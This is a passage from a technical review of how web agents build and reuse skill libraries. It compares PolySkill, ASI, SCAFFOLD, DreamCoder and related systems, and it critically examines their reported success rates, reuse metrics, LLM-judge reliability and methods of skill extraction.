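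Reusability depends heavily on the size of the library. Deleting the two skills that the agent never called directly would raise it to 100% without changing what the agent did in any of the ten tasks. A longer test also raises it, since each skill gets more chances to be called. A call counts even if it didn't help, so a skill that sent the agent to the wrong page would still count as reused.

Library size affects the comparison with ASI. *Beyond Domains* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports reuse rates and library sizes for both systems on tasks from unfamiliar domains. With updating, the reuse rate was 31.0% for PolySkill, which had 56 skills, and 23.6% for ASI, which had 66. If this rate is the share of a library's skills that the agent reused, it reused about 17 of PolySkill's skills and 16 of ASI's. Most of PolySkill's advantage on this measure would then come from having fewer unused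 skills, which is useful but isn't the same as reusing more skills in new domains.

Yu and colleagues also plotted reusability against the number of steps on shopping tasks. As reusability rose from 0 to over 20%, the average number of steps fell from about 6.1 to between 3.3 and 4.4. Part of that drop comes from how steps are counted, because a call to a skill counts as one step however many clicks it contains. ASI had the steepest fall in steps despite lower reusability, so reusability doesn't predict efficiency very well across systems.

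### Results on Mind2Web

Mind2Web contains more than 2,350 tasks on 137 websites in 31 domains. Its three test sets ask for progressively more transfer: 252 new tasks on websites that the agent knows, 177 tasks on new websites in domains it knows, and 912 tasks in new domains. Yu and colleagues built each library from 1,009 training tasks. A static library stays fixed during the test, while an updating one continues to grow as the agent works through the test tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the agent's model, the success rates (in %) were:

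| | New task, known site | New site, known domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-skill baseline | 53.8 | 56.2 | 62.3 |
| ASI, static | 52.3 | 54.9 | 57.3 |
| PolySkill, static | 55.4 | 57.6 | 60.1 |
| ASI, updating | 59.4 | 58.7 | 62.1 |
| PolySkill, updating | 63.2 | 61.3 | 63.4 |

The static library helped slightly in domains it covered. In new domains it scored 2.2 points below the same agent with no skills, and updating the library brought the score to 1.1 points above. These comparisons use a baseline of 62.3, but the four differences printed beside the scores all imply a baseline of 60.2, which would put the static library 0.1 below and the updating one 3.2 above. The standard error of the updating score is 2.7 points over three runs, so the gain in new domains is uncertain with either baseline. The finding that a static library gives little or no benefit in new domains is better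 supported. There, PolySkill's static library scored 1.6 points below the baseline with Qwen3-Coder, 0.8 below with GLM-4.5, and 0.2 above with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

This is what one would expect from the design, since a new domain has no suitable abstract class for the agent to inherit from. In He and colleagues' figures, the agent still used 22.7% of the static library's skills at least once in new domains, but those skills didn't raise its success rate.

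With updating, an agent that completes a few tasks on a flight-booking site learns skills from that site, so its later gains come partly from ordinary practice there. ASI, which has no abstract classes, benefited about as much from updating (7.1, 3.8 and 4.8 points on the three test sets) as PolySkill did (7.8, 3.7 and 3.3). PolySkill's lead over ASI, which is about 3 points with static libraries and between 1.3 and 3.8 with updating, is a better estimate of what the abstract classes contribute. The 9.4-point improvement on Mind2Web in the paper's abstract compares the updating system with the no-skill baseline, on websites the agent already knew.

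WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code platform, a map and other sites. With GPT-4.1, PolySkill scored 49.3% on it, ASI 46.5% and the baseline 38.5%. Most of PolySkill's lead over ASI comes from the shop and the code platform, and it did slightly worse than ASI on the forum and the map. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reported averages are 59.5% for PolySkill and 55.8% for ASI. But weighting each kind of site by its number of tasks gives 57.2% and 56.6%, and the same calculation reproduces the GPT-4.1 averages. The abstract also reports a gain of 13.9 points on unseen websites, but that number matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reported gain over its baseline on WebArena, where the agent builds its library on the sites it is tested on.

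### Specialists, fixed orders and free exploration

A second set of experiments shows more directly how much an agent learns about one shop by practising on another. Here the agent had no assigned tasks. It explored a shop, proposed its own goals, and saved skills from the attempts that the judge passed. Yu and colleagues used three shops: the WebArena shop, Amazon and Target. Some agents practised on a single shop for 50 rounds, some went through shops in a fixed order, and one chose its own shop in each of 150 rounds. Each cell gives the success rate and then the rate of skill use, both in %:

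| Practice | WebArena shop | Amazon | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 / – | 47.3 / – | 60.5 / – |
| WebArena shop only | 42.3 / 14.9 | 50.2 / 3.3 | 61.2 / 2.8 |
| Amazon only | 38.1 / 2.7 | 69.5 / 48.3 | 61.5 / 3.0 |
| Target only | 38.0 / 2.1 | 48.5 / 3.5 | 77.0 / 52.1 |
| Amazon, then WebArena shop | 40.2 / 12.3 | 65.3 / 42.7 | 62.5 / 3.1 |
| Amazon, Target, WebArena shop | 38.2 / 11.9 | 65.2 / 43.3 | 77.3 / 24.3 |
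| Target, Amazon, WebArena shop | 39.5 / 11.5 | 66.1 / 40.8 | 69.2 / 18.9 |
| WebArena shop, Target, Amazon | 42.1 / 10.8 | 70.5 / 43.2 | 76.8 / 23.3 |
| SkillWeaver, same order as above | 39.8 / 8.6 | 64.4 / 25.2 | 74.2 / 18.3 |
| Agent chooses | 43.1 / 14.6 | 66.7 / 36.4 | 75.2 / 19.4 |

Practice on Amazon raised success on Amazon by 22 points and on Target by one. The other specialists had similar results, with skill use between 2% and 4% on every shop they hadn't practised on. Although all of these agents had the polymorphic structure and all three sites are shops, the abstract class alone gave almost no benefit on a new shop. This is consistent with its role as a list of methods that still need steps. The figures don't show whether an Amazon specialist would learn Target faster than a beginner, because they record only performance after practice. Comparing learning curves on the second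 shop, with and without the inherited class, would answer that question.

Yu and colleagues emphasise the agent that chose for itself, which scored best on the WebArena shop. They call that benchmark "held-out", but the agent had also practised on that shop, so only the test tasks were new. It led the specialist by 0.8 points and the best fixed order by 1.0, a difference of one or two of the 187 tasks. The fixed order that began with the WebArena shop beat the self-choosing agent on the other two shops, by 3.8 and 1.6 points, and had the highest average over all three. The self-choosing agent had a higher average than the other two orders that covered all three shops. The results suggest that an agent can manage without a hand-made curriculum and lose little performance, which would matter in practice because nobody knows the best order in advance.

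The pattern was similar for GitHub and GitLab. The GitHub specialist scored 40.2% on GitLab, against a baseline of 38.9%. The GitLab specialist gained somewhat more, scoring 71.5% on GitHub against a baseline of 66.7%, and used skills 12.8% of the time. The agent that freely explored both sites scored 66.2% on GitLab and 84.0% on GitHub, the best result on each.

### Does learning a new shop spoil the old one?

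An agent that keeps learning may get worse at what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To test for it, Yu and colleagues took skill libraries learned on the WebArena shop, let the agents continue learning on Amazon and then on Target, and kept measuring their performance on the original shop. They ran the experiment three times. ASI's performance there fell significantly by the end, while PolySkill's stayed stable and ended 4.9 points above ASI's.

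The size of that final lead is weak evidence by itself, because PolySkill already led ASI by 5.1 points on the shopping tasks in the main WebArena results with GPT-4.1, which involved no later shops. The better evidence is that only one of the two curves fell.

Practising on more sites sometimes lowered an agent's score on an earlier one. An agent that practised only on GitLab scored 65.5% there, but one that practised on GitLab and then GitHub scored 48.3%, and skill use on GitLab dropped from 59.2% to 20.5%. An agent that practised on Target, Amazon and then the WebArena shop scored 69.2% on Target, against 77.0% for one that practised only on Target. Other orders lowered scores only slightly. The algorithm only adds skills, so the GitLab skills should still have been in the library. The agent was probably choosing badly from a larger set, which an abstract class doesn't prevent.

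### How much weight the headline figures can bear

In their introduction, Yu and colleagues report a reuse rate of 31% for PolySkill on unseen websites, against less than 18% for earlier methods. In their conclusion, they report that 73% of its skills transfer to unseen websites, against less than 31% for earlier methods. They do not define the 73% figure there, and reusability as formally defined cannot be both 31% and 73% for the same library and tests. The 31% reuse rate is safer to cite because He and colleagues report the same 31.0% for a specific test.

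Even the lower figure may overstate PolySkill's advantage. The introduction's "31%" and "less than 18%" appear to compare PolySkill with updating (31.0%) to ASI without it (17.4%). With updating, the figures are 31.0% for PolySkill and 23.6% for ASI; without it, they are 22.7% and 17.4%. PolySkill's advantage is about 1.3 times in both cases, compared with 1.7 times in the abstract, although the abstract's figure is for websites the agent has seen and the introduction's are for unseen ones. The abstract also reports a reduction in steps of over 20%, but He and colleagues' counts give 9% on WebArena and 13 to 14% on Mind2Web for the updating system.

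A language model also judged which Mind2Web attempts succeeded. Yu and colleagues took the judge's instructions from *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025). The judge extracts the task's key requirements, picks the relevant screenshots, and then gives a verdict. Xue and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human annotators for six web agents on 300 tasks. Agreement averaged 85.7% with o4-mini as the judge and 83.6% with GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues describe PolySkill's judge as GPT-4.1, which Xue and colleagues' agreement tables don't include.

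When a judge agrees with human labels 85% of the time, the success rate it reports can be off by much less than 15 points, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In *StructAgent* (2026), a judge of the same type, running on a different model, agreed with human labels on 129 of 150 attempts. It passed 7 failures and failed 14 successes, so it understated the success rate by only 4.7 points. Even an error of that size doesn't affect a comparison between two systems if it is the same for both.

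But the size of the error may vary between agents. In Xue and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o overstated the success of every agent, by amounts ranging from 3.4 to 10.5 points, and that spread is wider than PolySkill's lead over ASI. However, PolySkill and ASI are much more alike than those six agents were, since they ran on the same models and had the same kind of training tasks. The WebArena results offer some independent support, because He and colleagues, who list the same success rates, say they came from the benchmark's own checking programs. PolySkill's lead of about 3 points with GPT-4.1 on both benchmarks is probably real, though small.

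When GPT-4.1 was both agent and judge, it may also have favoured its own work. Xue and colleagues consider this a minor concern because their judge mostly looks at screenshots rather than model-written text. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found mixed results on phone tasks. With a simple judging method, GPT-5-mini wrongly passed 37.5% of the failed attempts by agents from its own model family and 10.7% of those by other agents. Much of that gap remained after correcting for how other judges treated the same agents. Across all six judging methods, the corrected gap was only 2.1 points and could have been zero, and another judge was harsher on its own family.

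The judge's mistakes also enter the library, because a trajectory it wrongly passes becomes a skill. The mobile benchmark sorts these errors into types: accepting a screen that only resembles the target, overlooking an unfinished task, and missing a constraint such as "cheapest". With the last type of error, a shop's `search_product` would ignore the maximum price, and every composite skill on that shop would inherit the fault.

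The tasks have also aged. Xue and colleagues sampled 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. The definition of success also makes a large difference. On test sets of the same three sizes, *SKILL.nb* (2026) reports low task success for every method it compared, with clearer signs of transfer in individual steps. PolySkill's 63% is therefore comparable only with other results that use the same judge and procedure.

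### Sites that fit no class, or two

The agent is given categories such as "shop" rather than discovering them. Mind2Web comes with domain labels, and in the exploration experiments, the user sets the domain, such as `shopping` or `dev_tools`, when starting the program, according to Yu and colleagues' code page. This makes the experiments easier than the open web, where the agent would first have to decide what kind of site it had reached.

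Using the labels to limit GPT-4.1 to skills from the same domain raised PolySkill's static score from 55.4% to 58.3% on known websites and from 57.6% to 58.9% on new ones, apparently because skills from other domains had been interfering. ASI improved by a similar amount when its library was limited the same way, so a good part of the benefit of categories does not depend on abstract classes.

Yu and colleagues list two kinds of site where the scheme is less useful. Rare sites may fit no existing category, so the agent starts a new class from one example and inherits nothing. Other sites combine several functions, such as social networking, selling and publishing. Python would allow a subclass to inherit from both a shop class and a forum class, but if both define `search(query)`, one definition takes precedence, and a user looking for a second-hand kettle might get forum threads instead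 of items for sale.

He and colleagues instead object that categories exclude too much. Writing a product listing in a shop's admin pages, opening an issue on GitLab and posting to a forum all involve filling in a title and a body and pressing a button. Their system, SkillMigrator, stores this pattern once and looks for pages with a similar layout in any domain. In new domains, with updating, it reused 35.4% of its skills against PolySkill's 31.0%, and needed 6.2 model-chosen actions per successful task against 6.9. Its success rate was 63.0% against PolySkill's 63.4%, and 3.6 points lower than PolySkill's on WebArena. Reuse across categories therefore reduced the number of actions the model had to choose but didn't raise the success rate. *SCAFFOLD* likewise found that general procedures such as logging in and filtering results carried over between sites, but only modestly between GitHub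 and shops.

A less rigid alternative is to carry over written guidance and let the model adapt it. *WebXSkill* (2026) tested an agent that had only skills from WebArena, given as step-by-step guidance. It scored 85.1% on live websites, 10.7 points above MAP, a comparison agent. This approach needs no category or new subclass, but the model has to interpret the guidance again on each site.

Even in a well-chosen category, two methods with the same name can do different things. Several of Yu and colleagues' shopping tasks ask the agent to proceed to the checkout page, and one tells it not to place the order. An agent that learned `checkout()` from such a task on Target would have a method that only opens the checkout page. If it then learned `checkout()` on another shop from a task that ended in a purchase, that version would also place the order. Both versions would match the abstract signature,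 and the judge would rightly pass both trajectories because each completed its own task. `find_and_purchase` would then buy the kettle on the second shop but stop at the checkout page on Target. A skill meant only to show the user the total would place an order on the second shop.

The signature cannot rule this out because, like Jiang and colleagues' callable interface, it leaves out the intended result. The abstract method would need to state that result, for example "the checkout page is open and no order has been placed", and each new implementation would have to be tested against it. PolySkill's algorithm has no such step. Its judge compares a trajectory with the user's instruction and never compares Target's `checkout()` with another shop's.

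## How are general skills extracted from records of past behaviour?

PolySkill writes each method from one successful attempt on one site, so its procedure doesn't separate what a task requires from what happened to be true during that attempt. Much of the work on skill induction, which means producing skills from one or more trajectories, is about separating the two.

### Learning from one success

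ASI, the 2025 system that PolySkill set out to improve, also works from one trajectory at a time. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* describes the procedure:

1. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded.
2. ASI deletes the steps that caused errors and shortens the agent's notes on its reasoning.
3. A model writes one or more functions that cover parts of the trajectory.
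4. The model rewrites the trajectory so that it calls the new functions, and ASI cuts off any primitive actions after the last call.
5. The agent starts the same task again, runs the rewritten trajectory, and finishes the task by itself.

The cut in step 4 prevents a false pass. In one example, the agent looks up a shop's reviews containing the word "satisfied" and sends the user the answer, 2. If the rewritten trajectory still included sending that answer, the agent would be right even if the new functions did nothing.

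ASI adds a function to the library if the judge passes the second attempt, the attempt calls at least one new function, and every call to a new function changes the page. New skills passed these fairly strict tests in only 15.6% of turns, while Agent Workflow Memory, which stores workflows as text and doesn't test them by running them, added skills in 31.4%. On WebArena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ASI scored 40.4%, compared with 36.3% for Agent Workflow Memory and 32.7% for the same agent without skills.

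A function can still contain details specific to the first attempt after passing a rerun on the original site, because those details still hold there. The review example produced two functions. `search_reviews` takes the search term as an input and works for any term. `open_marketing_reviews` clicks two links named "Marketing" and "All Reviews", so it works only where links with those names exist. Similarly, if an agent chose "Silver" while buying a kettle on shop A, a function with "Silver" written into it would pass the rerun but fail on a toaster sold only in white.

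ASI's skills showed the same weakness on other sites. A sorting function learned on WebArena's shop picks an option from a drop-down menu, but Target opens a sidebar instead. The agents often noticed such mismatches and rarely called those functions, but they did reuse the search function. On Target, the agent succeeded on 90% of tasks with ASI's skills and 80% without them, but the test had only ten tasks, too few to show much.

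### Comparing several successes

Suppose instead that the agent has bought three things on shop A:

| Step | First task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type in `search-box` | "steel kettle" | "toaster" | "desk lamp" |
| Click | `search-button` | `search-button` | `search-button` |
| Click a product | Third | First | Second |
| Choose a colour | Silver | White | Silver |
| Choose delivery | To home | To home | To home |
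| Click | `add-to-basket` | `add-to-basket` | `add-to-basket` |

The basic rule is that whatever varies becomes a parameter and whatever stays the same becomes the body of the skill. This works well for the search text and the colour, but badly for the product's position, because no caller knows before seeing the results that the right kettle will be third. A model that reads the instructions as well as the clicks can replace the position with a condition, as `put_in_basket` does.

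The rule also depends on the sample. "To home" stays the same only because none of these users wanted to collect their order from a store. All three tasks took place on the same shop, so comparing them cannot show that `search-button` is specific to that shop.

Trajectories often differ in length too, so comparing them row by row isn't always possible. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two household tasks. In one, the agent opens two drawers and looks at a desk and a bed before it takes a book. In the other, it visits two shelves and opens two drawers before it takes a mug. Both trajectories follow the same loop, in which the agent goes to the next place, opens it if possible, looks for the object, and repeats until it finds it. The system has a model rewrite each trajectory as a program with loops and branches, cut the programs into subgoals, and group the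 pieces that share a structure. It then writes one function per group and tests it on held-out tasks.

On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, Guo and colleagues compared writing skills from groups of trajectories with writing them from each trajectory separately. Grouping produced 5 skills and a success rate of 99.3%, while the separate method produced 43 skills and a success rate of 53.0%. The same agent scored 96.3% without any skills, so grouping raised its success rate by only 3 points, while the separate method lowered it by 43. With so many overlapping skills, the agent called the wrong ones or fell back on long fixed sequences of actions.

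ALFWorld suits this method unusually well. Guo and colleagues assume that an environment has finitely many states and that an action in a given state always has the same result, which isn't true of a live shop, where stock and advertisements change. On WebArena, their skills raised one agent's success rate from 23.9% to 29.1%.

### SCAFFOLD's learning cycle

*SCAFFOLD*, from September 2026, is the most complete attempt to apply trajectory comparison to websites. In each of five rounds, its agent attempts a set of tasks with its current library, and the system keeps the trajectories that pass the benchmark's own check.

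The system then groups these trajectories. It separates them by site, turns each instruction into an embedding, and merges groups while their average cosine similarity is at least 0.82. Varying this threshold between 0.78 and 0.86 changed the success rate by less than a point. A group needs at least two trajectories to produce a skill, so the system keeps any unmatched trajectory for later rounds.

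GPT-4o reads up to eight trajectories from a group and identifies which positions vary. It must justify each parameter by pointing to the exact words that differ between trajectories. It then writes a function of at most 30 lines, with a precondition and a postcondition. The system discards the function unless it runs correctly on a held-out task from the same group.

A new function may call any skill from earlier rounds. For example, `checkout_cheapest_in_category` calls `search_and_filter`, which calls simple skills for clicking text and filling in a field. In the next round, the model wrote `restock_pantry(items, budget)`, which calls the checkout skill in a loop. A skill that uses only primitive actions has depth 1, and any other skill is one level deeper than the deepest skill it calls. The library's average depth rose from 1.05 to 2.71 over the five rounds, and the deepest skill reached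 depth 5.

SCAFFOLD groups trajectories within each site, so comparing them cannot remove details specific to that site. Binding removes them instead, using a small model to match descriptions such as "the search input" to elements on the live page. Unlike PolySkill, SCAFFOLD keeps one set of steps and connects it again to each page.

Another small model checks the conditions. If the precondition fails, perhaps because a pop-up covers the page, the skill doesn't start and the agent carries on with other actions. If the postcondition fails, the system refreshes its view of the page, tries the skill once more, and then hands control back to the agent. Retrying is sensible for a search, but retrying a skill that places an order could buy the kettle twice if the first order went through and the confirmation page was slow to load.

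### Choosing skills by description length

Left alone, the library fills up with near-copies such as `login_v1`, `login_v2` and `login_with_email`. After every second round, *SCAFFOLD* therefore tidies it using the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. The principle is to choose the model that gives the shortest description of the model and the data together. Here the model is the skill library L, and the data are the successful trajectories:

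F(L) = Σ |σ| + Σ |parse(ζ | L)|

The first sum is the total length of the skills σ in the library. The second is the total length of the trajectories ζ when each is written as the shortest sequence of primitive actions and skill calls that reproduces it. Adding a skill increases the first sum, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the second by more.

For example, suppose the same five actions occur in a row in each of six trajectories, and each trajectory has eight actions. If each action or call counts as one unit, the trajectories take 6 × 8 = 48 units without skills. Storing the five actions as a skill takes 5 units, and each trajectory then needs one call and its three remaining actions, for a total of 5 + 6 × 4 = 29. If only one trajectory contained the five actions, the skill would add 5 units to the library and save 4 in that trajectory, so it would not be kept under the principle.

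A skill of n steps that replaces k stretches of behaviour saves k(n − 1) − n units. A five-step skill is therefore worth storing from its second use, but a two-step skill only breaks even at its second use and is worth storing from its third.

The count above leaves out parameters. If every call must also specify a query and a maximum price, a call takes 3 units and the total is 5 + 6 × 6 = 41, still below 48. With four parameters the total is 53, so storing the skill no longer saves units. The principle therefore favours general skills only when the differences between their uses can be stated briefly.

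With a larger library, each call also takes slightly more information to specify, because there are more entries to tell apart. In *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) measure this information in bits, so picking one entry out of 16 takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits and picking one out of 256 takes 8. They use this measure to train agents by reinforcement learning, with a penalty on successful trajectories that take many entries to describe.

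A penalty on the number of steps is simpler but can backfire. In an example from Xu and colleagues, it discourages an agent from searching a room because searching takes many steps, so the agent never finds the object. Their own penalty stays small for a long search made up of familiar routines. It improved success over both ordinary training and a length penalty in three test environments.

Xu and colleagues also prove that if a set of routines compresses enough successful trajectories well, it will probably compress future ones well. The guarantee covers only trajectories from the same source as the training sample, so it may not hold for a new website. It also applies only to how short the descriptions are, not to how often the agent succeeds.

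SCAFFOLD looks for improvements to F with three operations:

- **Merge:** if two skills lead to the same result at least 90% of the time on a sample of situations, the system keeps the shorter one.
- **Refactor:** if at least three skills contain the same run of three or more primitive actions, GPT-4o decides whether to make that run a skill of its own.
- **Prune:** the system deletes skills that no successful trajectory has used in the last two rounds, unless another skill calls them.

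A change must lower F without lowering the success rate on validation tasks. After five rounds, the library held 181 skills, compared with about 470 without compaction. Of these 181 skills, 64% had been used in at least two tasks, compared with about 21% without compaction. Much of that increase comes from deleting unused skills, as with PolySkill's reuse rate.

### DreamCoder

The method descends from work on program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from examples. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) learns to solve small programming problems by growing its own library of functions. It cycles through three phases. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve its current tasks. In the abstraction phase, it looks for functions that would make those programs shorter and adds them to the library. In the dreaming phase, it trains a neural network, partly on random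 programs written with the new library, to guess which functions a task is likely to need.

Ellis and colleagues state the aim of the abstraction phase in terms of probability. The best library maximises

P[L] × Π P[x | ρ] P[ρ | L]

where ρ is the program that solves task x, and shorter libraries and programs have higher probability. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum of lengths, so the most probable library is also the one with the shortest total description.

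DreamCoder also rewrites programs before comparing them. In one example, it has written one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. The two programs have little visible structure in common, but DreamCoder can rewrite each in about 10¹⁴ equivalent ways. In one pair of rewritten versions, both programs use `map`, a function that applies an operation to each item of a list. Ellis and colleagues devised a data structure that represents all these versions at once and takes minutes to compute, whereas listing them would take centuries.

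DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. Ellis and colleagues also tried versions that store every solution whole instead of compressing them, and DreamCoder solved more held-out tasks than these versions in every domain.

It can rewrite programs safely because its programming language has exact rules for when two expressions compute the same thing. A sequence of clicks on a website has no such rules, so SCAFFOLD has to run two skills and compare the resulting pages before merging them.

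### What SCAFFOLD gained, and from which parts

At the end of each round, *SCAFFOLD* trains the agent's underlying model on the successful trajectories and the lists of skills they used, a step called distillation. The model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is small by 2026 standards, so the scores below are not comparable with PolySkill's results on GPT-4.1. Besides SkillWeaver, the table includes SkillRL, which trains its model by reinforcement learning with a two-level skill library. The last column covers three kinds of live website (jobs, travel and government) that were absent from training. All figures are success rates in %.

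| | WebArena | VisualWebArena | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent without stored experience | 16.8 | 12.4 | 18.1 |
| SkillWeaver | 29.1 | 21.5 | 25.8 |
| SkillRL | 31.6 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| SCAFFOLD | 42.7 | 36.3 | 43.5 |
| – without distillation | 34.7 | 28.4 | 34.0 |
| – without skills that call skills | 36.4 | 30.5 | 36.1 |
| – skills from single trajectories | 38.1 | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| – without the held-out test | 39.0 | 32.6 | 39.7 |
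| – without compaction | 39.6 | 33.8 | 40.0 |

SkillWeaver doesn't train its model, so the fairest way to compare its skill extraction with SCAFFOLD's is to use SCAFFOLD's score without distillation. SCAFFOLD still leads by 5.6 to 8.2 points, and distillation adds another 8 to 9.5. The effects of the skill library and distillation are hard to separate completely, because the library also improves the training data. SCAFFOLD scored 38.6% on WebArena when it trained on the same trajectories with every skill call replaced by its clicks, and 30.4% when it trained on its own successes without ever having a library.

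Requiring at least two trajectories per skill raised the WebArena score by 4.6 points in this comparison and by 3.1 in a separate sensitivity test, so the benefit is moderate and its exact size uncertain. Every click inside a skill counted towards the same 30-step limit for all the systems, so the gains don't come from allowing more actions.

The cross-site test trained each system on one website and tested it on another, for all 30 ordered pairs of six sites. SCAFFOLD completed 35.9% of tasks on average and SkillWeaver 16.6%. For example, after training only on Amazon, SCAFFOLD completed 38% of tasks on the job site ZipRecruiter and SkillWeaver 19%. Users search, filter, select and confirm on both sites. Part of the gap probably reflects SkillWeaver's site-specific functions, but SCAFFOLD's model had also been trained on its own successes, and the results don't show how much that contributed.

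A test with shuffled pages isolates binding better. The experimenters randomly permuted hidden attributes, such as element codes, on every page load. SCAFFOLD fell by 2.1 points on WebArena, to 40.6%, and SkillWeaver fell by 4.4, to 24.7%. When SCAFFOLD used fixed element codes instead of descriptions, it scored 41.2% on normal pages but only 33.5% on shuffled ones, so nearly all of its robustness came from binding elements at run time. A hybrid version stored each element's location and called the model only when that location no longer fit. It kept almost all of the accuracy with 62% fewer calls to that model. Shuffling doesn't change the wording or layout, though, so it is a much milder change than moving to another shop.

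*SCAFFOLD* lists several limits of its method. Writing the skills depends on a strong model and accounts for about 70% of the cost, although replacing GPT-4o with the open model Qwen2.5-72B lowered the WebArena score by only 1.9 points. The method also needs a reliable check of whether each task succeeded. The score fell from 42.7% to 40.2% when a language model judged success, as it does on the open web. The search for a shorter library makes one improvement at a time, so it can miss larger reorganisations. Gains shrink when the new sites differ in kind from the training sites. Distillation also made the model worse, by up to 1.2 points, on some tasks it could already do.

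### Same clicks, different goals

Compression favours action sequences that repeat in the record, which contains actions but not their purposes. Suppose the five shared actions in the example above are to open a menu, pick the first order, tick its box, click "Next" and click "Confirm". In three trajectories the "Returns" tab was open, so these actions returned a kettle. In the other three the "Buy again" tab was open, so they ordered another kettle. Extracting the sequence as one skill still saves 19 units, the same as if all six trajectories had served one purpose.

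The opposite error is to miss a common purpose behind different actions. Clicking a Save button and pressing Ctrl+S do the same thing, and *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) points out that agents can often complete one instruction through different menus, shortcuts or orders of steps. If three of the six trajectories did the shared part with the mouse and the other three did it with five keystrokes, compression would find two skills, each used three times. The total length would be 5 + 5 + 6 × 4 = 34 instead of 29, and the library would hold two skills for one job.

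One remedy is to label actions by what they achieve before looking for repetition. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels actions at four levels: the raw input, its function and what it changes on the screen, the method it belongs to (such as "search" or "edit"), and the goal of the task. The researchers built the scheme to compare people's behaviour, and found that blind and sighted users differed sharply in their inputs but largely used the same methods. A skill extractor could look for repeated methods instead of repeated clicks, but it would then depend on the labels, which matched those of human annotators for 77% to 87% of actions, depending on the type of label.

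SCAFFOLD partly protects against both errors. It compares the results of two skills when merging them, so it can unite a mouse version with a keyboard version. Grouping by instruction usually keeps returns and repeat orders apart, but the refactoring step looks for identical runs of clicks in any skill, whatever its purpose. A shared run is harmless as long as each skill that calls it opens the right tab first. However, the run also becomes a skill that the agent can call directly, and it may do so with the wrong tab open.

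Two systems that compress skill texts, both named *SkillZip*, deal with this more explicitly. *SkillZip* (2026), which shortens individual skills, doesn't merge identical-looking instructions if they apply under incompatible conditions. It also keeps rules that occur only once, because a rare rule may still be necessary. The other *SkillZip* (2026), which compresses whole libraries, describes two skills that load data in nearly identical ways but then pass it to different checks. Merging them because their text is similar could obscure the differences between the checks and make the result unsafe to run.

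### Merging many small lessons

*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for repeated lessons rather than repeated actions, and stores them as written instructions in the SKILL.md format. An agent first attempts a few hundred tasks, using either a human-written skill or a rough draft by a language model. Separate copies of the model then each read the record of one attempt and propose an edit to the skill. If the attempt failed, the copy can open the files, compare them with the correct answer and try out a fix. It proposes nothing if it can't establish why the attempt failed.

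The model then repeatedly merges the edits in small groups until one remains. It is instructed to keep lessons that recur in independent trajectories and discard unusual ones. In one run on spreadsheet tasks, 323 proposed edits were reduced largely to four procedures, each supported by between 16% and 55% of the edits. They included recalculating formulas and reading the values back, and deleting rows in an order that doesn't corrupt the sheet.

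Ni and colleagues' method, like MDL, treats whatever recurs as probably general. Unlike a search for repeated actions, it can draw the same lesson from two agents that recalculate formulas with completely different commands. However, it relies on a model's judgement instead of counting, and it doesn't rerun any tasks to check the merged skill before agents use it. Discarding unusual lessons could also remove a rare but important rule, although the method keeps some task-specific details in separate reference files.

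Ni and colleagues started from Anthropic's spreadsheet skill, which raised the score of a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on held-out tasks from 27.7% to 48.3% but lowered that of a 35-billion-parameter model from 19.0% to 9.7%. After each model revised the skill using its own trajectories, the larger model scored 69.8% and the smaller one 29.7%. Storing the lessons separately and retrieving the closest one for each task led to lower scores, 56.0% for the larger model and 20.5% for the smaller.

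The skills often worked for other models and tasks, but the benefit was uneven. A skill that the smaller model developed from a rough draft raised the larger model's score on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables, by 57.7 points, to 81.4%. Anthropic's unrevised skill already gave 74.7% on the same test, so much of the gain came from starting with a poor draft. Another revision, based only on the larger model's successes, lowered that model's score on the test by 10.4 points.

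Merging everything at once also avoids a problem with editing a skill after each new trajectory, which *SkillEvoReg* (2026) describes as a form of overfitting. Each edit is based on a few recent trajectories but affects every later task, and can break something that worked before. When Ni and colleagues compared the two approaches, merging took about 3 minutes and editing one trajectory at a time took about an hour. The merged skill was better for the larger model on all three spreadsheet measures, but slightly worse for the smaller model on two of them.

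### How often extracted skills help

Each of these systems looks good in its own evaluation. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests extraction more broadly, using a deliberately simple method. A model attempts a set of training tasks. An "extractor", which may be the same model or a different one, then lists patterns from each attempt and merges them into one written skill. The first model uses that skill on new tasks from the same domain. The merging broadly follows Trace2Skill but leaves out refinements such as the interactive study of failures.

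Huang and colleagues tested 150 combinations of six models that used skills, five that extracted them and five domains. The skill helped in 75% of the combinations and caused negative transfer, a worse result than with no skill, in 25%. Each average change below is the mean of the 30 results they give for that domain.

| Domain | Combinations with a worse result | Average change in score (points) |
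|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 13% | +3.6 |
| Software engineering | 13% | +2.1 |
| Calling software tools | 17% | +2.9 |
| Web search | 33% | +2.3 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 47% | +0.5 |

Most losses were small. None on ALFWorld exceeded 3.5 points, and the largest anywhere was 5.7, so some of the 25% may be noise even though each result is an average of three runs. The largest gain was 14.7 points. But in all of these tests, the model used a skill drawn from its own experience in the same domain, which ought to be the easiest kind of reuse.

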